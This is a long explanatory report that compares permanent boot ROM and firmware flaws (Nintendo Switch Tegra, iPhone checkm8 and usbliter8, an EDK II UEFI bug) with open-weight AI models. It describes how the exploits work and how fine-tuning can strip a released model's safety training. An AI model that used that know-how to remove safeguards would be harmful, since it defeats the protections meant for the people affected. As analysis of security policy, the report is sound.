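# Unpatchable boot ROM and embedded firmware flaws as a precedent for open-weight AI models

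## Why some products cannot be fixed after they ship

A boot ROM is the first code that a chip runs when it receives power. The manufacturer writes this code into read-only memory while making the chip, and nobody, including the manufacturer, can change it afterward. Any mistake in the code stays in every device built around that chip for as long as the device exists. Millions of phones and games consoles have shipped with such flaws, and the built-in software of some medical devices is nearly as hard to change.

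A company that publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, cannot correct or take back the copies people have downloaded. Hardware makers have faced a similar problem for decades, so their record is some evidence of what happens to people who depend on a product its maker can no longer change. However, models differ from chips in ways that limit how far this evidence applies.

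### How a device starts up

When someone switches on an iPhone, the main processor immediately runs the code in the boot ROM. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes this code as "implicitly trusted", meaning nothing checks it before it runs. According to a technical analysis on the programming site Habr, the boot ROM sets up the basic hardware, then verifies and starts the next piece of software. If start-up cannot continue, it puts the phone into a recovery mode in which a computer can send replacement software over a cable.

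The verification relies on digital signatures, which Apple computes with a secret key for each piece of start-up software it releases. The boot ROM contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but not produce one. If anyone alters a single byte of the next stage, the signature no longer matches and the boot ROM does not run that stage. Each stage checks the one after it in the same way, up through the operating system to the apps. Engineers call this sequence the chain of trust. ISEC's *iOS Platform Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, explains that Apple can update everything from the second stage upward but cannot modify the boot ROM, which Apple calls SecureROM. Secondary processors in the same phone have their own boot ROMs and built-in keys, so a single phone contains several pieces of code that nobody can repair.

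Designers put the first boot code in read-only memory because if the maker could rewrite it in the field, so could an attacker who stole the maker's key or found a hole in the update process. That attacker could replace Apple's public key on a phone, for example, and every later check would then accept whatever software the attacker chose. If Apple could rewrite the boot ROM of a phone it had already sold, the phone would need a key and signature-checking code to tell Apple's rewrite from an attacker's. That code would become the first link in the chain, so it would have the same weakness if it could be rewritten and would itself be a boot ROM if it could not.

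The maker accepts boot ROM code that it can never repair because attackers can't replace that code either. It also keeps the code short to leave fewer places for mistakes. But any mistake that remains is unusually valuable to attackers, because it can let them take control of the boot ROM while it runs, before any of the later checks, without having to rewrite it.

Chip makers can also make a choice permanent with a fuse, a one-time switch on the chip that the factory sets electrically and nothing can reset. A chip may come off the production line with its internals still accessible, so that engineers can load test software or, on some designs, write small corrections to the boot ROM. Before the product goes on sale, the factory sets fuses that block this access. After that, a mistake that would have been easy to fix may be permanent.

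### Degrees of fixability

People use "unpatchable" loosely, and products differ a good deal in who can still change them and where.

In the most extreme cases, nobody can fix a product after it ships. The checkm8 exploit, which appeared in September 2019, is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in the boot ROM of most Apple mobile devices of the time, including the iPhone X. Habr calls the flaw unfixable. Apple can update the software that runs after the boot ROM, but removing the flaw itself requires a different chip.

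Makers can fix some flaws only in the factory. Nintendo's Switch console, for instance, had a flaw in the boot ROM of its Tegra chip that could be corrected only in consoles still on the production line. A factory fix doesn't help people who already own the device, but later buyers may get a corrected hardware revision (a later production version of the same chip or device), and the maker can stop producing more flawed units.

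Some embedded firmware, the software built into a device, accepts updates only from equipment that professionals operate. A patient with a pacemaker, for example, may have to visit a clinic for an update. Such a fix reaches only the people who come in, and someone has to spend time on each of them.

Finally, owners can update some products over a network, but only slowly. A flaw in server firmware that became public in October 2026 suggests that even these products, which seem the easiest to fix, can stay vulnerable long after a fix is available.

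### A server flaw with a fix that has yet to arrive

The TianoCore project maintains EDK II, an open-source codebase from which most hardware makers build their UEFI firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. On 22 October 2026, TianoCore published an advisory about a flaw catalogued as CVE-2026-97631 and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10.

The flaw lies in code that lets a machine load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk, a routine step when companies set up servers in bulk. During a network boot, the firmware copies each incoming error message into a 504-byte field, but the copying loop miscounts when a message is longer than that, and the excess spills into neighbouring memory (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*). According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an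 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker who can reach the machine at that moment can reliably crash it. To run their own code, the attacker must also know the exact firmware build on the target.

In a laboratory, Google's researchers took over a machine's firmware, modified its signature checks, and started an unsigned operating system. Secure Boot, the PC version of signature checking at start-up, was still enabled. The design of the chain of trust makes this failure predictable, because whoever controls an early link controls what the later links accept.

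Reports disagree about the flaw's age because they count from different dates. Coverage in October gave 16 years, counting from November 2010, when a programmer copied the code into the part that handles IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Google and Anthropic later traced the faulty length calculation to April 2008, which makes the original mistake 18 years old.

Both companies found the flaw separately, using AI models. Google's firmware security team found it in May 2026 with a review process built on its Gemini models. The process cross-checks candidate findings and tests whether an attacker could reach the code before an engineer looks at them. An unreleased Anthropic model found the flaw in early September, working from the code alone. It also wrote a fix with tests, which Anthropic's researchers verified before passing it to the maintainers. Two independent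 discoveries about four months apart make it fairly likely that somebody else with similar tools could have found the flaw too, and Faisal reports that Anthropic drew the same conclusion.

Under coordinated disclosure, people who find a flaw tell the product's maker first and publish after an agreed time. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company notifies maintainers privately and gives them time to issue a fix before it makes details public. The finders of the EDK II flaw had agreed on January 2027. But the firmware supplier AMI publicly posted a proposed fix in September, with a description of the vulnerability, according to Dan Goodin's Ars Technica report, which is reproduced in Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026). TianoCore merged a fix into its source code on 15 October and published the advisory a week later,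 some three months ahead of schedule. Goodin worried that a public fix also shows skilled attackers where to look. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what was wrong.

From that point, TianoCore's own copy was fixed, but nearly all other copies were still vulnerable. Firmware suppliers such as AMI, Insyde and Phoenix build on EDK II, and server makers build on the suppliers' firmware. Each has to produce and test new firmware for its own models, and then server operators have to install it and restart machines they would prefer to leave running. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned on 30 November that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines.

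The flaw is exposed only while a machine boots over a network. In the meantime, server operators can switch off network booting or, if they need it, restrict who can reach the machines while they start. Either step is a compensating control, a protection placed around a flawed product that cannot be fixed, or cannot be fixed yet. Most households do not boot machines over a network, so the flaw does not affect them. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, told typical home users that they had no immediate cause for concern.

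EDK II is probably a severe case of a general problem. Anthropic (2026) reported that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about one in eight. Some of the others will be recent reports that maintainers have not had time to address, and some projects may have fixed a flaw without announcing it. Even so, AI models have made finding flaws much easier, and writing and installing fixes has not sped up to match. This is a problem for products that are slow to update and a worse one for products that nobody can update, because a flaw that might once have stayed hidden for a device's useful life is now more likely to be found while people still depend on it.

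### Open weights

In October, TianoCore had corrected its own copy but could not correct anyone else's. A developer that publishes a model is permanently in nearly the same position.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) defines weights as the numerical parameters that set a model's behaviour, and open-weight models as those whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify. The term is narrower than "open source" because a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data and much of the code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still run and change it, which is what matters for the question of who controls a model after release.

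Developers usually build in safeguards, meaning training or filtering intended to stop a model from giving harmful help. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can strengthen a safeguard overnight, add a filter, or close the account of a customer who misuses the model. Publishing the weights gives up most of this control. The published file does not include filters that run on the developer's servers, and anyone running the model can delete a filter supplied alongside the weights. The model keeps its safety training, but users can alter that by fine-tuning, which is further training on new data that adjusts the weights and so changes how the model behaves. People routinely fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as teaching one the vocabulary of a trade. The same procedure can remove a safeguard, at what Özcan and colleagues call "minimal cost and effort". They also cite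 research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for something else, and in which standard tests often missed the change.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, as TianoCore did, but it cannot replace the copies people have already downloaded. Those copies work without any connection to the developer and can be copied again. Each holder decides whether to switch. A company that runs servers generally wants the patched firmware and is only slow to install it, whereas somebody who downloaded a model to misuse it has good reason to keep the old one. Licence terms do not help much either. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta, whose licence prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes anyway.

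The traditional remedy for defective physical goods is a recall, in which the maker corrects, replaces or removes products already sold. In US medical-device law, the term includes corrections made in the field, so the product need not go back to the factory. A recall requires a definite number of objects, each in one place at a time. If a developer takes down its download page, no one can download new copies from it, but every existing copy keeps working.

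Nobody can alter a boot ROM, so its flaws are permanent, but so is everything the designers got right, and an attacker has to work with the code as it is. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter their copy, but the developer cannot. Even if the developer released the model with excellent safeguards, the first person who wanted to remove them might succeed.

Cases involving either kind of product can be compared by asking what the maker checked before shipping, what anyone could do afterwards, and who bore the burden. For EDK II, Faisal reports that maintainers had revised the faulty code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had tested it with malformed input, all without anyone noticing the flaw. The source code was corrected promptly, but fixes elsewhere were slow. The work falls mainly on the suppliers who must rebuild their firmware and the operators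 who must install it, with no single maker responsible for the code to share it. The Hacker News notes that the package containing the flaw had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, even though CERT/CC's *Vulnerabilities in EDK2 NetworkPkg IP stack implementation* (2024) had already warned of nine other flaws in the same package.

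## Nintendo Switch: a missing length check in the Tegra boot ROM

The faulty code in EDK II miscounted the data it was copying, but programmers could correct the source. In April 2018 two groups of researchers published details of a similar mistake in the boot ROM of the Tegra X1, the Nvidia chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. About 15 million consoles were in circulation by then, according to JonLuca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses*, and neither Nvidia nor Nintendo could correct the code in any of them.

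Katherine Temkin, a security researcher with ReSwitched, wrote the most detailed account. ReSwitched documented how the console worked and developed unofficial software for it. Temkin called her attack Fusée Gelée, French for "frozen rocket". The other group, fail0verflow, had experience with earlier consoles and called its version ShofEL2. Both attacks use the same flaw, catalogued as CVE-2018-6242.

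### The error

Tegra chips have a USB recovery mode, which lets a factory or repair centre load a small program when a device cannot start normally. Its code is in the boot ROM because it has to work when all other software on the device is missing or damaged. Devices sold to the public also have this mode, so the boot ROM accepts a recovery command only if it has a valid signature.

A USB connection also involves routine messages that need no signature. In one of them, the computer requests the device's status and specifies the maximum number of bytes to return. Under the USB standard, the device should send the amount requested or the amount it has, whichever is smaller. A status is two bytes long, so a correct device never sends more than two bytes, however many the computer requests.

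Temkin, in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, reconstructed the code from the machine instructions in the ROM. When a computer requests the status of the whole device, the code correctly sets the length of the reply to two bytes. When it requests the status of a single channel within the connection, the code sets the length to whatever the computer asked for, up to 65,535 bytes. The code makes the same error for two other kinds of request. A later comparison is meant to pick the smaller length, but it runs only after the chip has copied the data. In the faulty cases it also compares the requested length with itself, so it would not have limited the copy even if it had run earlier.

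The chip prepares its reply by copying the data into a small reserved area of memory. If the copy is too long, it overwrites the memory beyond that area, including the stack, where the processor records which instruction to return to after each task. Anyone who controls the new values can choose what the processor does next. The ROM also stores incoming recovery data before it checks the signature, so an attacker can put unapproved code in memory.

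Ordinary computers have defences that often stop an attacker from using this kind of mistake to take control. A stack canary is a known value placed beside the return addresses. If it has changed, the program halts before using them. Memory protection stops the processor from running anything stored in an area meant for data, and address randomisation moves code and data around so that an attacker doesn't know where to aim. The Tegra boot ROM had none of these defences. Temkin supposed that the designers left out canaries to limit complexity and save scarce memory.

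At the end of a normal start-up, the boot ROM blocks access to its own code and to the secret keys stored in the chip's fuses. The attack takes control before that happens, so it exposes both.

A simple test could have found this flaw. Temkin's report notes that a flawed chip answers an oversized status request with more than two bytes, which anyone can observe without seeing the source code. fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit* called the bug "so obvious" that several people had already found it independently. Whatever testing Nvidia did before it committed the code to silicon missed this departure from the published USB standard.

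Nvidia was also selling a chip without the flaw before the Switch went on sale in March 2017. According to the company's notice, reproduced in G5 Cybersecurity's *Security Notice*, the Tegra X2, launched in 2016, and later chips are unaffected. The Switch used the older X1. Nvidia may not have known about the mistake, since a rewrite of the USB code could have removed it unnoticed. But if someone had noticed it, Nvidia could still have corrected the chips that went into the first consoles.

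### Factory patches and the fuse that ends them

The factory can correct a Tegra boot ROM by storing patches, which Nvidia calls ipatches, in fuses on the chip. Before sale, the manufacturer burns another fuse, which marks the chip as a production unit and blocks access to the patch fuses. Temkin's report therefore proposed no solution for devices already in consumers' hands.

Temkin nevertheless thought the restriction was sound, because attackers could exploit any means of patching the ROM after sale. In a Q&A quoted by Kotaku Australia (2018), she called the immutability "actually a good thing in terms of security", even though it left every affected Switch permanently vulnerable to her attack.

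Nvidia was able to fix an about equally serious flaw in the bootloader that runs after the boot ROM on many Tegra devices, because the bootloader, unlike the boot ROM, could be replaced. The bootloader loaded the next program without checking the destination address, which let an attack called Selfblow defeat signature checking completely. A researcher, Triszka Balázs, reported the attack to Nvidia on 9 March 2019, and Nvidia released an update on 18 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Quietly Patches Tegra 'Selfblow' Exploit*. The Switch uses a different bootloader and was not affected.

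The boot ROM flaw also affected products other than the Switch, including Nvidia's Shield tablet and Google's Pixel C, according to TechCrunch. Toradex, which sells small computer modules that other companies build into their equipment, found that four of its product lines might have the flaw. Toradex told customers in *Information about NVIDIA® Tegra USB Recovery Mode Vulnerability* (2018) that the flaw mattered only if they relied on signature checking at start-up, and that the company planned no action.

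Cisco went further with its Webex Room video-conferencing units, which contained the same chip. In June 2018 it released an update that permanently disabled recovery mode, even if a customer later went back to older software (Cisco, 2018). The faulty code was still in the ROM, but an attacker needs recovery mode to reach it. This compensating control worked almost as well as a repair, and it reached units that customers already owned. Cisco sent the update automatically to units it managed through its cloud service, while customers who managed their own units had to install it.

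It is unclear whether Nintendo could have done the same, because Cisco did not explain how its update worked. On a retail Switch, the production fuse prevents anyone from burning other fuses, except for a group reserved for the console maker, according to Nintendo Switch Brew's *Switch System Flaws*, a catalogue that console researchers maintain. Disabling recovery mode also removes the last way to revive a device whose start-up software has failed. *Unbricking SHIELD TV (2015) with a Bootrom Exploit* (Lu, 2022) describes repairing a dead Nvidia television box at home. The official recovery process required a signature that only Nvidia could produce, so Lu used the boot ROM flaw to bypass that requirement.

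### Publishing a flaw that has no fix

According to TechCrunch, fail0verflow first mentioned the exploit publicly in early January 2018. Later that month it reported the flaw to Google, because many Android devices used Tegra chips, and began a 90-day wait before publication. According to Android Authority, that period ended on 25 April. Temkin and ReSwitched had found the flaw separately and reported it to Nvidia, and Nintendo and other companies that used the chips then learned of it. Temkin agreed with Nvidia to publish on 15 June, or sooner if another group made the flaw public.

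By this time the flaw was a poorly kept secret. Nintendo Switch Brew lists five people or teams who found it independently, plus "many others". Team Xecuter, a group with an equivalent attack, was already advertising a modchip it planned to sell. A modchip is a hardware add-on that lets a console run software its maker has not approved. Both Temkin and fail0verflow expected piracy to be a large part of the device's appeal.

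Disclosure came before the agreed dates. Palumbo's *Nintendo Switch Hack Released Alongside Linux Port* reports that somebody leaked the contents of the Tegra X1 boot ROM on 23 April, and TechCrunch reports that an anonymous hacker released an exploit. Temkin responded by publishing her report and working code. The group fail0verflow followed within about a day, slightly ahead of its own deadline.

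Temkin argued that the usual case for coordinated disclosure fails when a flaw can't be patched. Other people already had the exploit and at least one group planned to sell it, so further secrecy would mainly keep owners unaware of a risk that attackers understood. She told The Register, in *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one*, that once somebody has shared an unpatchable exploit, even in "underground" circles, she would rather the public have the details so people can defend themselves.

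This is a convincing case for warning people, although the warning helped some more than others. Switch owners could do little with it. Temkin's report suggested moving to another device "where possible", but few people would do that when an attacker needed physical access to the console. Businesses had more to gain. Cisco had an update ready within two months, and Toradex's customers learned which modules to worry about.

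Temkin also released a working exploit, and it is less obvious that users needed one to protect themselves. Her other motive matters more here. She considered Team Xecuter unscrupulous and told readers she was happy to do what she could "to reduce their profitability", which a free alternative might achieve. She also had an interest of her own, since she was developing Atmosphère, unofficial system software that people would install using the flaw. The members of fail0verflow were open about a similar conflict, writing that they had long been wary of releasing exploits that people might use mainly for piracy, but thought somebody else would release this one anyway.

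Nintendo would probably have gained little if Temkin had held back her code for another 53 days, until 15 June. Nvidia already knew about the flaw and could prepare a factory patch whether or not the public knew. Waiting would not have protected consoles that had already left the factory, and a rival exploit was circulating. The early release probably made hacking a Switch easier for some people a few weeks sooner, but it is hard to find much other harm in it. Public attention may also have given the companies an extra reason to hurry.

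### What Nintendo could still do

Nintendo said little, telling TechCrunch, "We have nothing to announce on this topic." Over the next few years, it changed new consoles and took other measures that reached the ones people already owned.

The quickest change was at the factory, where a correction that needed no new chip design reached buyers within about three months of the flaw's publication. *Fusée*, the project documentation for the program that starts Atmosphère, says that consoles with a corrected boot ROM were on sale from June 2018. On 10 July, the Switch hacker SciresM reported new units that resisted the attack, probably because of updated ipatches, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018).

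Those consoles still came with a separate flaw, called déjà vu, in version 4.1.0 of the system software. Nintendo could fix it with an ordinary update and had done so by version 8.0.0. But SciresM advised anyone who wanted a hacked Switch not to update, and owners who declined the update could keep the flaw for as long as they liked.

The more thorough fix was a hardware revision, code-named Mariko. Fortune (2018) reported in October that Nintendo planned a new model for 2019, and the revised console went on sale that August. Nintendo Switch Brew records that its chip removed the USB flaw and several other hardware weaknesses, including one that let the graphics processor read and write most of the console's memory. The revision did not end attacks on the chip family. The same catalogue describes an exploit from late 2018 that gives access to a separate security processor, and lists no hardware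 fix for it.

Neither change helped the consoles already sold. Nintendo had sold nearly 20 million by the time of Fortune's report, and most of those had left the factory before any correction, so roughly 15 to 20 million consoles are permanently flawed.

Nintendo could still change the system software on those machines, and did so repeatedly. Version 5.0.0 rearranged memory to work around the graphics processor's weakness on existing hardware, and 6.2.0 changed how the start-up software obtained one of its decryption keys. These updates closed other routes into the console and made hackers do more work, but they could not close the boot ROM route because it gives an attacker control before any of Nintendo's software runs. Richard Leadbetter, a technology editor quoted in GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*, said hackers could undo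 any software-level fix with enough time and effort.

TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* repeated a claim that consoles updated to version 5 were safe from the attack. That is almost certainly wrong, because the flaw is in the boot ROM, which system updates cannot change. The group fail0verflow said its exploit would work on any system software, "past or future".

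Nintendo's protection against downgrades had the same limit. As JonLuca explains, each major update requires a certain number of burnt fuses. If the console has too few, the update burns more, and if it has too many, the software won't start. This stops owners from going back to an older version with known vulnerabilities. But the bootloader, which runs after the boot ROM, makes this check, so anyone who takes over the boot ROM can start a different bootloader and skip it.

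Online bans did more, because Nintendo enforced them on its own servers, where the exploit gave nobody any control. JikGuard's *Nintendo reportedly rolls out hardware patch following Switch exploit* (2018), which reproduces a Game Developer article, includes SciresM's warning that Nintendo was permanently banning consoles on which it found pirated software. A ban takes away online play and other network services, which many owners value more than running unofficial programs, but it does not stop anyone from playing pirated games offline. Nintendo also has to detect misuse before it can ban a console, and fail0verflow said that normal software could not detect its exploit. An owner could start Linux, then return to the official system without leaving a trace.

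Legal action was the slowest measure. Team Xecuter went on to sell SX Pro, a dongle that plugged into the console and cost about $60, according to Emulation General Wiki. In October 2020 US prosecutors announced charges against three alleged leaders of the group. One of them, Gary Bowser, pleaded guilty in 2021, and in February 2022 a court sentenced him to 40 months in prison. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and $10 million to settle a separate civil suit. The case may well have deterred other sellers, but the dongles already sold kept working, and Temkin's free code had been public for more than two years before the charges.

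### Who was harmed

Most people who used the exploit on a Switch owned the console and wanted to back up saved games, run emulators of older consoles, install Linux or play games they had not paid for. The word "attacker" is awkward for these owners, because the signature checks they bypassed protected Nintendo's control over what their own consoles could run.

Owners who did not want to hack their consoles were in little danger. The exploit requires a cable and brief physical access to the console, and it has to be repeated after every restart. Daring Fireball's *Nvidia Tegra Flaw Allows Nintendo Switch to Be Jailbroken* (2018) rejected the phrase "nightmare scenario" for this reason, reserving it for flaws that can be exploited remotely. The risk was greater for Cisco's conference units, because any visitor to a meeting room can reach one, and someone who tampered with it might be able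 to listen in on its owner. Cisco therefore had a stronger reason than Nintendo to act on its customers' behalf, although it knew of no malicious use.

Some of the harm was to people who hacked their consoles. According to Emulation General Wiki, SX Pro included an anti-piracy measure that disabled the console if the buyer tried to figure out how the dongle worked. Owners also faced bans, and because a ban can apply to the console itself, a second-hand buyer may be unable to go online with it.

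The exploit could also harm players who did not use it. GamesIndustry.biz expected that access to game software would lead to more cheating in Nintendo's online games. Nintendo Life's *Revised Switch Units With Homebrew Bug Fix Are Now Appearing At Retail* (2018) said that some hacking had already harmed other users, though neither publication gave figures.

Companies that sell games presumably lost money to piracy, but the amount is hard to estimate because many people who copy a game would never have bought it. The flaw did not visibly damage Nintendo's business in 2018. Fortune reported in October, nearly six months after the flaw was published, that Nintendo's most recent quarterly sales were up 9%. Even so, Nintendo had to pay for years of software changes and enforcement because of a mistake in code that Nvidia wrote.

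## iPhone: checkm8 in 2019 and usbliter8 in 2026

Nintendo bought its flawed boot ROM from a supplier, whereas Apple designs the main processors in its phones and writes their boot ROMs itself. Apple has still shipped two serious flaws that it can never repair. The checkm8 exploit uses a mistake in Apple's own code, and the later usbliter8 exploit starts from a fault in a component that Apple bought. Between them, they work on every iPhone launched from the 4S in 2011 to the 11 in 2019, and on many of Apple's tablets and watches.

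### A stale address in the recovery code

A programmer known as axi0mX published checkm8 on 27 September 2019, describing it as an exploit for "hundreds of millions of iOS devices", according to The Register's *Got a pre-A12 iPhone?* (2019). It works on Apple's A5 to A11 chips. Hatleback, Dormann and Manion catalogued the flaw as CVE-2019-8900 that December for CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws. They listed the iPhones from the 4S to the X as vulnerable, along with certain iPads, Apple Watches, iPods and Apple TVs.

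The flaw is in the code for the phone's recovery mode, which Apple calls DFU (Device Firmware Update) mode. *The One Weird Trick SecureROM Hates* (Todesco, 2019), a talk at a security conference in Seoul, explained the error. When DFU mode begins, the boot ROM reserves a buffer, a temporary area of memory for incoming data. When a transfer starts, the ROM stores the buffer's address so that the data goes there. When DFU mode ends, the ROM releases the buffer for other uses but does not erase the stored address. If someone has interrupted a transfer, the next DFU session can begin with the old address still stored. The chip then writes incoming data into memory that may by then hold something else.

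Programmers call this mistake a use-after-free. Like the overlong copy in the Tegra chip, it lets an attacker overwrite values the processor relies on and so take control of it.

On most of the affected chips, though, the mistake had no visible effect by itself. The ROM reserved the same amounts of memory in the same order every time, so the new buffer landed where the old one had been and the stale address was correct again. Todesco notes that the phone did not even crash. To exploit the mistake, researchers had to combine it with another small error that left some memory occupied from one session to the next, which moved the new buffer somewhere else.

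Unlike the Tegra flaw, this one was hard to find by testing. A tester at Apple could have triggered the mistake repeatedly without seeing the phone misbehave. Finding it before the chip went into production would probably have required someone to read the code and check what happened to the address afterwards, or a tool that tracks which memory is in use.

### The fix that gave the flaw away

In the summer of 2018, while testing iOS 12, Apple fixed a use-after-free in the USB code of iBoot, the updatable start-up software that runs after the boot ROM. The boot ROM is essentially a cut-down iBoot, and Habr reports that the two share most of their code, including the part that handles USB. axi0mX saw the fix and found the same error in the ROM.

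Researchers call this comparison of old and new code "patch diffing." It takes far less work than searching the whole program for a mistake that may not exist. Turning this mistake into a working exploit was harder, and axi0mX said it was "not trivial" on most devices. But axi0mX was sure that many researchers had seen the patch. axi0mX also thought that at least a couple of others had probably exploited the flaw.

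That guess looks right. On the day checkm8 appeared, a researcher called littlelailo published a description of the same flaw and claimed to have found it in March. The source code of iBoot and the boot ROM had also leaked in February 2018, according to Habr, so anyone willing to use stolen code could quickly check a suspected flaw. About 15 months passed between the first iOS 12 test versions and the public exploit. Nobody outside the groups concerned knows how many people were using the flaw privately by then.

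The public fix for EDK II may have helped attackers in the same way, but that danger shrinks as server operators install the fix. Owners of phones with an A11 or earlier chip had no fix to install, so attackers will be able to use what Apple's correction revealed for as long as those phones are in use.

It's hard to argue that Apple should have left the iBoot flaw unfixed. Phones with the A12 chip, which went on sale in September 2018, resist checkm8, so leaving the flaw in iBoot would have given attackers a route into those phones that Apple could easily close. The fix achieved much less on older phones, because an attacker with a cable could instead exploit the ROM, one step earlier in the boot process. Apple was in effect protecting its new customers while somewhat disadvantaging its existing ones. That would be defensible even if Apple had fully understood the tradeoff.

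A company that finds an error in shared code can look for every unpatchable copy before it publishes the fix, on the assumption that others will look afterwards. That gives it time to prepare other protections and stop making flawed units. The Register reported that Apple was still selling the iPhone 8, which has the vulnerable A11 chip, when checkm8 appeared more than a year after the iBoot fix. It is not public whether Apple knew by then that the ROM contained the same error.

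### Three short packets

On the day checkm8 was released, Ryan Stortz of the security company Trail of Bits urged journalists, activists and politicians to move to an iPhone with an A12 or later chip. No public boot ROM exploit undermined that advice for almost seven years. On 18 June 2026, Paradigm Shift's *Introducing usbliter8* (2026) described a working exploit for the boot ROM of the A12 and A13, and of the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches. The affected phones are the iPhone XS, XR and 11 families and the second-generation SE. Paradigm Shift thought the A12X and A12Z, used in some iPad Pros, could be attacked too, but did not build a version for them.

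These chips handle USB with a controller designed by Synopsys, a company that sells ready-made designs to chip makers. Every request over USB begins with a setup packet, which the USB standard fixes at 8 bytes. The controller writes each setup packet directly into memory and advances its write address by the packet's length. After three packets, it moves the address back 24 bytes to the start of the buffer to reuse the space.

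The figure of 24 is correct only for three packets of 8 bytes each. If the packets are *n* bytes long, the address ends up 3*n* − 24 bytes from where it began. For 8-byte packets, that is 24 − 24 = 0. For 4-byte packets, it is 12 − 24 = −12, so the controller writes the next packet starting 12 bytes before its buffer, over whatever the ROM keeps there.

Ordinary equipment would never have revealed this error. Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026) explains that a normal USB controller cannot send a setup packet that short, so the exploit runs from a small programmable board that produces the electrical signals itself. To find the error, testers would have needed equipment built to violate the USB standard and a reason to suspect a component that worked correctly with everything else.

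The controller's bad arithmetic alone does not make a chip vulnerable. On the A11, Apple's USB driver, the ROM code that operates the controller, resets the writing address, so the error never builds up. On the A14 and later chips, a correctly configured filter limits which memory the controller can reach and blocks the stray write. On the A12 and A13, the driver does not reset the address and the filter is misconfigured. Paradigm Shift says the exploit needs this "configuration flaw" in the filter as well as the hardware bug.

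The A12 was therefore safer than the A11 against checkm8 but less safe against usbliter8. Whoever changed the driver between the two generations may not have known that the reset protected against anything, since nobody had publicly described the controller's fault. Engineers also tend to review added code more closely than removed code. The A14's correct filter may likewise have been ordinary good practice rather than a response to this flaw. Such filters are valuable because they protect against mistakes that nobody has found yet.

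Apple bought the controller from a supplier and inherited the supplier's assumptions along with the design. Apple might not have found the fault by reading its own ROM code, because that code relied on the controller to handle malformed packets sensibly. Other companies use the same family of controllers, and some of their products may have the same fault. Whether an attacker could exploit it depends on each product's driver and memory protection.

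### The Secure Enclave as a second barrier

Both exploits require the phone itself, in DFU mode and attached to a cable, so neither works over the internet. With the right board connected, usbliter8 takes less than two seconds, according to The Hacker News' *Unpatchable 'usbliter8' Exploit Breaks Apple A12 and A13 SecureROM Boot Chain* (2026). The effects of checkm8 end when the phone restarts and loads its normal software, which Hatleback and colleagues say overrides any software changes made during the attack.

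The more important limit is the Secure Enclave, a separate processor on the same chip with its own boot ROM. It combines the owner's passcode with a secret built into the chip to produce the keys that decrypt the owner's files, and it restricts how often anyone can guess the passcode. Controlling the main processor does not reveal those keys. Entering DFU mode also restarts the phone, after which most files stay encrypted until somebody enters the passcode. Hatleback and colleagues concluded that an attacker without the owner's PIN or fingerprint could not reach information that the Enclave protects.

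Stortz nevertheless recommended a passcode that includes letters. According to Apple's security documentation, each guess takes about 80 milliseconds because the calculation is deliberately slow. At that rate, someone who got around the limit on guesses could try all one million six-digit codes in about 22 hours. Trying every six-character code made of lower-case letters and digits would take more than five years. A long passcode is a compensating control that owners can apply themselves with only some inconvenience, and it still helps if the Enclave's other protections fail.

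In July 2020, Team Pangu, a Chinese group of iPhone researchers, presented a flaw in the Secure Enclave's boot ROM on older chips. Exploiting it required control of the main processor's start-up, which checkm8 provided. The two permanent flaws, each limited on its own, were more serious in combination.

Apple could still change the software that runs on the Enclave after its ROM. In iOS 14, released that September, Apple made the Enclave halt if it received a request for the owner's data on a phone that had started through DFU mode. The developers of checkra1n, a tool that uses checkm8 to remove Apple's software restrictions, found that they could defeat this protection on the A10 with the Pangu flaw. They could not defeat it on the A11, so they told owners of the iPhone 8 and X to remove their passcodes before using the tool. Apple could protect fairly well against a flaw it could not repair,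 but only on phones whose Enclave was secure enough to enforce the protection.

The checkm8 exploit also works on the T2, a security chip in many Intel Macs sold from late 2017, because Apple based the T2 on the A10. The T2 checks the Mac's start-up software and manages its disk encryption, so an intruder with physical access could interfere with both. By reusing its own chip design, Apple carried the flaw into a product that most people would not connect with an iPhone.

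CERT/CC's severity score reflects the limits on checkm8 better than its permanence. Hatleback and colleagues gave the flaw a base score of 5.6 out of 10. Under the formula they used, it would have scored 8.5 if attackers could reach it over a network. The formula lowers a score when an official fix exists but cannot raise it when a fix is impossible.

### A flaw worth keeping secret

Checkm8 requires physical access to the phone, which stops most criminals but not a police force or border agency that has already seized it. Companies that sell to such agencies took an early interest in the exploit. Todesco's list of contributors to checkra1n includes staff of Cellebrite, which makes tools for extracting data from phones. Elcomsoft, another forensic company, built checkm8 into its own toolkit. With the owner's passcode, investigators can use an exploit like this to copy far more from a phone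 than an ordinary backup contains. Without the passcode, they are mostly limited to data that the Enclave does not protect.

Elcomsoft began work on usbliter8 as soon as it appeared. By 15 July 2026, less than four weeks after publication, the company had released a modified version for the A12 that worked with more of the existing software. It hoped other developers would adopt this version as a standard.

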